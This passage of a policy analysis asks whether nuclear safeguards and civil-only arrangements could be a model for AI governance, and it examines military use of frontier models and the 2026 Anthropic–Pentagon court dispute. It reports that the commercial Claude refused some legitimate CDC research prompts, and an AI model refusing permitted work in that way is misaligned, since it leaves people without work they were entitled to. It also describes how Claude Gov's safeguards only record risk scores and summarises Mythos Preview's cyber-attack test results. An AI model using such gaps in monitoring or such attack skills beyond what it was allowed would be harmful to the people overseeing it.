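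In 1972 the IAEA published INFCIRC/153, the model for its inspection agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Paragraph 14 allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military activity that the NPT does not forbid. The state must tell the agency about the activity, confirm that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and agree not to make nuclear explosives with it.

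The state and the agency then agree when safeguards will stop and how the state will report. The agency must keep track of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, but has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil and Australia have opened talks with the IAEA about such arrangements for nuclear-powered submarines.

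An AI version of paragraph 14 would let C withdraw a model for signals intelligence if C promised not to use it for, say, attacking computer networks. The agreement could record which model C had taken and for how long. Submarine fuel can be measured again when it returns to a civil store, but C's return of a model file would not show what its agency had done with the model or whether it had kept a second copy.

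### How inspectors check nuclear material

The IAEA relies mainly on a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy, which it supplements with seals and cameras. Plant operators measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each part of a site, and take stock at intervals. Inspectors compare the operators' records with the state's reports and make measurements of their own. For each period they calculate:

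missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, adds 400, ships out 420 and finds 74 in the final stocktake. The missing amount is 100 + 400 − 420 − 74, or 6 kilograms.

Somebody may have taken the 6 kilograms, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. The IAEA's reference figure for measurement uncertainty at plants that separate plutonium is 1 per cent. If that applies to the 400 kilograms that passed through the plant, the standard error is 4 kilograms. Measurement error alone would then produce an apparent shortfall of 6 kilograms or more about once in 15 years. Inspectors would have good reason to recheck the records, but not enough evidence to accuse the operator of theft.

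The IAEA judges how serious a loss is by comparing it with a **significant quantity**, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and the plant's loss is just under that. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, the same 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone is therefore weakest at the largest plants, where inspectors depend more on frequent stocktaking and surveillance.

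Inspectors also need to know how quickly a state could turn missing material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA calls this the **conversion time**, and its published estimates depend on the form of the material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
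| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium within about a month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An inspector who visited a store of plutonium metal only once a year might discover a theft long after the thief had finished a bomb. In the earlier calculation for State C, *p* would therefore have to be the chance of discovery early enough for A and B to act.

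This kind of accounting would not work for a model's weights. If C's agency secretly copied the file, the common centre would have one copy at the start of the year and one at the end, and the calculation would show nothing missing. Fine-tuning could also convert the model to military use quickly.

### Whether AI has anything to count

Critics of the nuclear comparison emphasize this difference. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can track, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Minval's Russian version of the essay adds that private companies lead AI development under strong commercial pressure, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and still control them closely. It also notes that nuclear technology has a fairly limited range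 of uses, while AI is entering almost every industry.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that civil and military uses are far harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States' nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aim to keep those countries' programmes civil. But the AI system that helps a scientist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

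The line between civil and military nuclear activities is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France reprocesses fuel for its power stations, and some civil research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, although Klyman and Piliero describe plutonium reprocessing and bomb-grade enrichment as having no peaceful purpose. The 1946 consultants thought even uranium mining was too dangerous to leave to nations. Euratom and INFCIRC/153 needed special provisions for defence partly because the same material could have both civil and military uses.

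Even so, most countries can have nuclear power without using either of the two processes that Klyman and Piliero single out. An equivalent for AI would be a step that armed forces need but civilian users, such as hospitals, don't. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author conclude that AI has no obvious counterpart to weapons-grade material. This makes it hard to copy the bargain behind Atoms for Peace, in which countries received civil technology in return for limits on weapons.

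Hatz and a co-author suggest looking at dangerous capabilities instead. Under an "if-then commitment", developers may continue until a test shows that a model has reached an agreed danger level, and then restrictions apply. That level could serve as something like a weapons grade for AI, but it would not necessarily separate civil from military models. A hospital's research model might cross it while an army's logistics model stayed well below.

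Defenders of the comparison would count chips, since each chip can be in only one place. Inspectors could adapt the nuclear calculation by starting with the chips a country has, adding deliveries, subtracting those it scraps or exports, and comparing the result with what they find in its data centres. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control computing power in this way, since only a few countries make the necessary chips, but they think it is nearly impossible to stop misuse once a model exists.

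Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get without them. They doubt that chips are scarce enough for this. Taiwan's TSMC does dominate production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable ones.

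The smuggling shows that chips get past export controls, but it is weaker evidence against an agreement in which both countries register their chips and admit inspectors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which gives a rough idea of what such an agreement might achieve. If the two countries had ten million chips between them, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to train a frontier model. A small percentage error in accounting for plutonium at a very large plant can likewise hide a dangerous amount.

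The way AI improves gives Horowitz and Kahn a stronger objection. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb changes slowly, but developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computing power. A chip limit would therefore have to fall over time, as MAGIC's limit on computation would, and lowering it would take computing power away from lawful users.

Horowitz and Kahn point out that a single bomb, even an old and crude one, changes a country's position in world politics, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The IAEA can base its accounting on 8 kilograms of plutonium because that is roughly enough for one bomb. No number of chips marks a similar threshold, unless superintelligence gives its first owner a lasting advantage, which they consider possible but unproven.

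Panda (2026), a nuclear policy writer, is more hopeful in *Trust, but P(verify)* about borrowing from nuclear verification. Panda warns against planning only for the worst case and recommends preparing technical methods before governments are ready to negotiate. Panda also stresses definitions. A chip agreement would have to settle some difficult ones, such as which chips it covers and whether a data centre that sells computing time to an army is civil.

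It is harder to verify that chips stay in civil use than that plutonium does. To turn civil plutonium into a bomb, a state has to take it out of the civil system, and inspectors may notice the loss in the accounts. A chip can switch from processing hospital records to processing intercepted messages without leaving its rack. Counting chips could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, as in MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, but inspectors enforcing a civil-only rule would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

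## How well earlier civil-only arrangements held

Atoms for Peace helped establish the IAEA and many of the rules of nuclear trade, but Hatz and a co-author conclude that it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. India is the clearest example.

### India's civil reactor and the 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. CIRUS started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai. Its operators could take the fuel out early, while the plutonium in it was still pure enough for an efficient bomb, and India built a plant at Trombay to extract that plutonium.

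The suppliers had few ways to check the promise. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, notes that IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal.

The suppliers had several warnings. In 1968 Canadian experts told US diplomats that India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium. According to Firstpost's report on the declassified papers, they thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year, which is one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. A 1972 US cable, published by the History and Public Policy Program, mentions a "blackout" of Indian statistics on plutonium production that had begun about 18 months earlier. Also in 1972, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board judged that India could easily divert enough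 material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It was the first country to make a bomb from materials imported for peaceful purposes, as Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) points out. The test surprised the US government. Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, attributes this partly to policymakers giving India low priority, which left intelligence agencies with no sense of urgency.

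India said it had broken no agreement because the device was a peaceful nuclear explosive. This claim was less far-fetched in 1974 than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging canals and extracting gas, and the 1956 agreements did not rule out such explosions. But the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. India replied that it did not intend to develop weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned Indira Gandhi that an explosion would lead Canada to reconsider its help. She called his concern "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group.

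*Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), a US diplomatic cable sent on the day of India's 1974 nuclear test, reviewed Indian officials' statements about their plans and found no deception. A year earlier, Gandhi had said openly that India was studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design, according to a report by the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione that Dawn covered in 2006. But the suppliers had known for at least three years before the test that India interpreted "peaceful purposes" differently from them, and they had let India keep the reactor and the heavy water.

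Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010 and produced much of the plutonium for India's weapons. A and B would likewise be unable to recall a model's weights from C.

The test also changed the rules for other buyers. It showed officials in Washington that exports for peaceful purposes could help spread nuclear weapons, as Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) note in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of a book on US policy. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such trade.

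### India's civil and military lists

In 2005 the United States offered to resume civil nuclear trade with India if India separated its civil facilities from its military ones. India's separation plan, published in March 2006, covered 22 power reactors that were running or under construction. India agreed to put 14 of them under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them under earlier agreements, so the plan added eight.

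| Civil list: 14 reactors under safeguards | Outside safeguards: 8 reactors |
|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | Tarapur 3 and 4 |
| Rajasthan 1 to 6 | Kaiga 1 to 4 |
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Madras 1 and 2 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | |
| Narora 1 and 2 | |

The civil list covered about 65 per cent of the 22 reactors' generating capacity. India also kept its fast breeder reactors, which can produce high-quality plutonium, off the list. It agreed to close CIRUS in 2010 and reserved the right to decide which future reactors would be civil.

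All eight reactors outside safeguards supply electricity to the public. India's plan defined a civil facility as one that India itself had decided was not relevant to its strategic programme, so a power station could do only civil work and still be classed as military. Inspectors can learn from the list where they may go, but not what India uses the other reactors for.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules in 2008, and India's safeguards agreement took effect the next year. Since then, the IAEA has regularly reported that the material and facilities under safeguards in India have remained in peaceful use.

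Critics of the deal were more worried about its effect on the other eight reactors. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civil reactors use 300. If it can import 300 tonnes for those reactors, it can use everything it mines for weapons without diverting any of the imported uranium. A shared AI model could have the same effect. If C's hospitals used the common model, C could move the engineers and chips that had served the hospitals to its intelligence agency.

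### Whether civil nuclear help spreads weapons

Political scientists have studied how typical India was. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

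Fuhrmann's finding covers help that suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. However, a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil help, so some agreements may have resulted from a country's weapons ambitions rather than caused them.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about power stations. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, his main dataset records whether the country began to pursue nuclear weapons in the following year. The one-year lag makes him less likely to mistake an effect of a weapons programme for its cause.

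| What Miller compared | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors already running | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

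The higher rate in the first row, which seems to support Fuhrmann, comes from only about four weapons programmes. One was Iran's, which began while Iran had suspended work on its power reactor during the war with Iraq.

Countries that can afford power reactors are also richer and more industrial than most, which makes it easier for them to build bombs. To account for these differences, Miller used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event. Before adjusting for wealth and industry, he found that an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7, or 2.1 without Iran. After the adjustment, the figure fell to 1.4, while an industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24.

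Miller ran nine versions of this analysis. In seven, an energy programme slightly lowered the estimated odds, but none of the nine results was statistically distinguishable from no effect. He acknowledges that his tests have limited power because weapons programmes are so rare. The results give little support to the idea that power reactors greatly increase the risk, but the tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

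Miller accepts that civil reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects offset this. The first is that foreign intelligence agencies watch countries with power reactors closely. However, the agencies were not much more accurate about these countries. They underestimated fewer of the weapons programmes but overestimated 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for countries without power reactors.

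The second is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Taiwan started a secret weapons programme before it built power reactors, then came to rely on American fuel for them. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because they feared losing nuclear supplies.

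This pressure did not always work. India and Pakistan used their energy programmes to justify plants that later made material for bombs, and the United States waived its sanctions on both when it had other priorities. France built its bomb before the United States had a strict policy.

Miller objects that Fuhrmann's cooperation agreements are a poor measure of nuclear energy, since more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never began to build a power reactor. He also leaves out research reactors, because many countries have one without ever developing nuclear power. But he accepts that cooperation agreements in general may raise the risk. When Fuhrmann reviewed Miller's later book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, he praised its account of how the threat of sanctions deters governments. He asked about the history of American policy and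 the role of the NPT, and did not reopen the argument about power reactors.

The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann studied a much broader range of help. CIRUS, a research reactor, fits his account better than Miller's. It produced no electricity for the public, so India could use it for a bomb without risking its power supply.

A country that has not built a bomb may still be able to build one. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium but did not acquire weapons. Fifteen of them had energy programmes. Several of the 21 could build a bomb fairly quickly if they decided to.

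Dependence on a supplier would restrain states that use some shared AI models but not others. A nuclear power station needs new fuel every year or two, which gives its supplier regular opportunities to object. A state with its own copy of a model's weights needs no further deliveries, although its copy will gradually fall behind the frontier. A common body could cut off a member's access only if it ran the model itself.

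### Plutonium that was meant to be unfit for bombs

The consultants behind the 1946 plan hoped that denaturing would make some nuclear fuel safe to leave under national control. For plutonium, the idea depended on how long the fuel stayed in a reactor. Uranium in the fuel first turns into plutonium-239, the form that weapons designers want. If the fuel stays in longer, some of the plutonium-239 becomes plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before a bomb has fully compressed its plutonium, so that the bomb blows itself apart with a much smaller explosion.

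Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, while plutonium from the used fuel of a typical power station might contain 24 per cent. An 8-kilogram bomb core would hold 480 grams of plutonium-240 at 6 per cent and 1,920 grams at 24 per cent, so the second core would give off about four times as many neutrons from spontaneous fission. Plutonium-240 is so similar chemically to plutonium-239 that a state can't separate them by ordinary chemical methods.

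Within weeks, in April 1946, a panel of scientists from the wartime bomb project said that denaturing would not always prevent a weapon, though it could make one much less effective. They advised against relying on denaturing alone.

In 1962 the United States exploded a device in Nevada that used what it called reactor-grade plutonium, supplied by Britain. It announced the test in 1977 and later disclosed that the yield was below 20 kilotons. It has not published the plutonium's exact composition, and in 1962 "reactor-grade" covered some plutonium that was better suited to weapons than what most power stations produce today. The test is therefore weaker evidence that plutonium from modern power stations can be used in a bomb than people sometimes claim.

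The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state with only a first-generation design could use reactor-grade plutonium to make a bomb with a reliable yield of at least one or a few kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. The department thought an advanced weapons state could make bombs from this plutonium that were about as good as those made from weapons-grade material. The IAEA now applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to almost all plutonium, whatever its grade.

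Denaturing was an early attempt to draw a line by capability. It made bombs harder to design, but less so for skilled designers, so it was least effective against the states with the most experience of nuclear weapons.

### Enriched uranium that cannot serve defence

A strict civil-only rule can also be expensive for members that keep a military programme. The United States has this problem with tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. About 5.5 per cent of it decays each year, so the government has to keep making more. It does so by placing special rods in the reactors at Watts Bar, a Tennessee power station that also supplies electricity to the public.

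Those reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which American power companies can buy from several suppliers. But much of the uranium on the market carries peaceful-use obligations, which are promises to the countries that supplied the uranium or the enrichment technology. The only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico, uses technology from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. The US government has long held that its agreement with those three countries prevents it from using the plant's uranium to make tritium for weapons.

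Uranium with and without these obligations can be physically identical. Officials track the difference in their accounts, and owners can sometimes exchange obligations without moving any uranium. The last American enrichment plant that could make large amounts of unobligated uranium, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013. Since then, the government has diluted highly enriched uranium from its own stocks, and it expects this to meet the need for unobligated uranium into the 2040s.

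For the longer term, the United States is paying for a separate supply. In September 2025 its nuclear weapons agency awarded BWX Technologies a contract worth about 1.5 billion dollars, which includes a pilot enrichment plant for defence needs. Part of this cost comes from how officials interpret the agreements, and in 2014 the Government Accountability Office recommended that they review their position. If C accepted a similar rule for a shared AI model, it would have to pay for a second model for its intelligence agency, even if the two models had similar abilities.

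The United States treats its own power stations less strictly. For decades it had mostly kept civil power reactors out of weapons production, but in 1998 it chose a civil power station to make tritium for its nuclear weapons. Officials argued that tritium is not a fissile material and that the station's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, belongs to the federal government. The government kept its promise to foreign suppliers but deliberately relaxed its own separation of civil and military work.

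### Civil-only rules in European research

European governments have also pooled research under civil-only rules. The particle physics laboratory CERN has the firmest of these. Under a rule in its 1953 convention that still stands, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's members have given up little by accepting its civil-only rule. Britain and France developed nuclear weapons in national laboratories while they belonged to CERN, and CERN's research into fundamental particles was of little direct use in that work. The rule also covers only CERN's own work. In 1993 CERN made its World Wide Web software free for anyone to use, including armed forces. An AI laboratory could likewise follow the rule and still supply any army with its models by publishing their weights.

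The European Space Agency (ESA) has a looser rule. Its 1975 convention commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". Like India's suppliers, ESA's members had to decide what "peaceful" means, and they gradually came to interpret it as non-aggressive, which allows defence uses. ESA helped develop Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, which includes an encrypted service that armed forces can use.

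In November 2025 ESA's member governments went further and gave the agency an explicit role in security and defence. They backed the European Resilience from Space programme, for which ESA had requested about 1 billion euros. One of the programme's aims is to give governments frequent, detailed satellite images for security purposes. The convention's wording has not changed, but members had gradually reinterpreted one word of it over the years before ministers openly approved the new position.

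Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. The separate European Defence Fund, of about 8 billion euros, supports military research. The civil rule applies to a project's aim, so researchers can get a grant for a drone that inspects power lines even if an army might later buy its navigation software.

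The European Commission has tried to relax this rule through legislation. In early 2024 it consulted on three options: keeping the existing rules and improving links between the programmes, dropping the civil-only rule in parts of the next research programme, or creating a separate fund for dual-use research. In April 2025 it proposed a narrower change to the current programme, which would let the European Innovation Council, which invests in new companies, support some defence and dual-use technology. The European Parliament and member governments reached agreement on it late that year.

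The Commission's plan for the next programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of about 175 billion euros, goes further by opening it to dual-use projects. Supporters argue that having separate funds means paying twice for similar technology and makes it harder for armed forces to use civil advances. Many universities worry that defence work would bring secrecy and limit cooperation with researchers outside Europe.

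## What defence and intelligence agencies need from frontier models

Armed forces buy general-purpose AI models as well as small specialised ones, like those that steer drones, which makes it harder to split civil from military AI. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

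### Five uses and what each depends on

Intelligence analysts read, translate, summarise and connect reports, and general models already do this for lawyers and journalists. An intelligence agency also works with secret material, but it can supply this with each request instead of training a model on its archive. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, in June 2025. It said the models refuse less often to work with classified material, interpret intelligence documents better and are more proficient in certain languages and dialects. Most of their capability still comes from the general model, though State C's intelligence agency might want extra training for a dialect that rarely appears in public text.

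Cyber operations also depend mainly on general ability. An attacker has to find a flaw in a network's software and write a program that exploits it. The network's own engineers look for the same flaws to repair them, and may write a similar program to prove that a flaw is serious. An intelligence agency adds knowledge of the target, flaws it has kept secret and servers that are hard to trace to it.

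Targeting support relies more on specialised data. Software that finds a missile launcher in a satellite photograph needs many labelled military images, which a hospital or bank would never collect. A general model can then compare the result with other reports, check it against a list of protected sites and draft options for a commander. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described a US Army corps's use of the Maven Smart System, which combines such tools. She reported that about 20 people using it matched the work of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of that reduction in staff probably came from image recognition and from linking sensors and maps in one system, so a civil frontier model could not have achieved it alone.

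How much a general model can help with weapons design depends on the weapon. Nuclear laboratories rely on secret simulation programs and on measurements from more than 1,000 test explosions, the last of them in 1992. A general model trained on public data lacks this knowledge, but it can still speed up simulation code, work through the physics or search published research. Drone design relies much more on ordinary engineering, such as work on motors, batteries and electronics.

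Logistics and planning are the closest to civil work. A supply officer choosing which spare parts to ship, and through which port, has much the same problem as a retailer. The secret part is the data on where units are, what ammunition they hold and what they plan to do. War planners also have to judge how an enemy will react. They have few past cases to train a model on, so they would depend heavily on the model's general reasoning.

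These judgements are rough because agencies publish little about how well a model performs with and without their own data. But an agency can usually supply its secret material in a request or through a connected tool, so it can use someone else's weights without disclosing that material.

### Civil models on classified networks

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* described the model as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network and use the model for national security research.

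Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, jointly announced that the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 by 28 August. OpenAI had released o3 to paying customers in April. Venado runs the model on its own chips, so it must hold a copy of the weights. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, expected OpenAI's models to advance both its scientific missions and national security, so one copy could serve both purposes.

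Claude Gov is weaker evidence that agencies use exactly the same weights as civilians, because Anthropic adapts it for national security users. It does show that one family of models can serve both. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how safeguards differ between the two versions. The commercial Claude's safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

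In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Civil researchers who study dangerous diseases may need fewer restrictions than the public too.

The US military also has a general AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and offered it to about three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. It later added models from OpenAI and xAI. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information, and much of its use is for ordinary office work, such as drafting documents and doing research.

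Agencies still depend on developers for improvements. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to supply a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before operational use.

### The origin of Mythos Preview's cyber skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in important software. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these skills, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

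Outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the training data. The word "explicitly" also does not rule out indirect practice, because a model that learns to repair code will see many flaws. But in either case, Anthropic did not have to try to build a cyber weapon to get a model with these skills.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, independently tested Mythos Preview on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

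AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network. A full attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the results do not show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected one. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but a newer version had done so by May.

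The California court cited news reports that named the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, and NASA, the civil space agency, as early users of Mythos. A civil pool that wanted a model only for writing and repairing software could likewise end up with one that C's intelligence agency would want for attacks. Developers could try to remove the model's attack skills afterwards, but they would have to avoid making it worse at programming.

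### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic was an established defence supplier, with a Top Secret facility clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement, won in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

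In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was more concerned about control. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's worries understandable but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence contracts. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court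 later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and formally designated the company on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the contract wording and said they were "very close".

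Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March: paused the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
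| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). The administration then removed the label and took other steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude (PBS, *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*). In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

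The appeals court was more concerned with what Anthropic could do before deployment. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that a government lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not require the government to show bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic's role in training the model was enough, even though the government had dropped its claim of tampering after deployment.

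The majority and Lin also disagreed about the government's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. If this was the CDC episode, it involved the commercial version and is weaker evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

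Both main rulings stand for now. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

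On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

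Michael also told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described broader restrictions than the two prohibitions that Lin found still in dispute, so he may have been referring to earlier terms.

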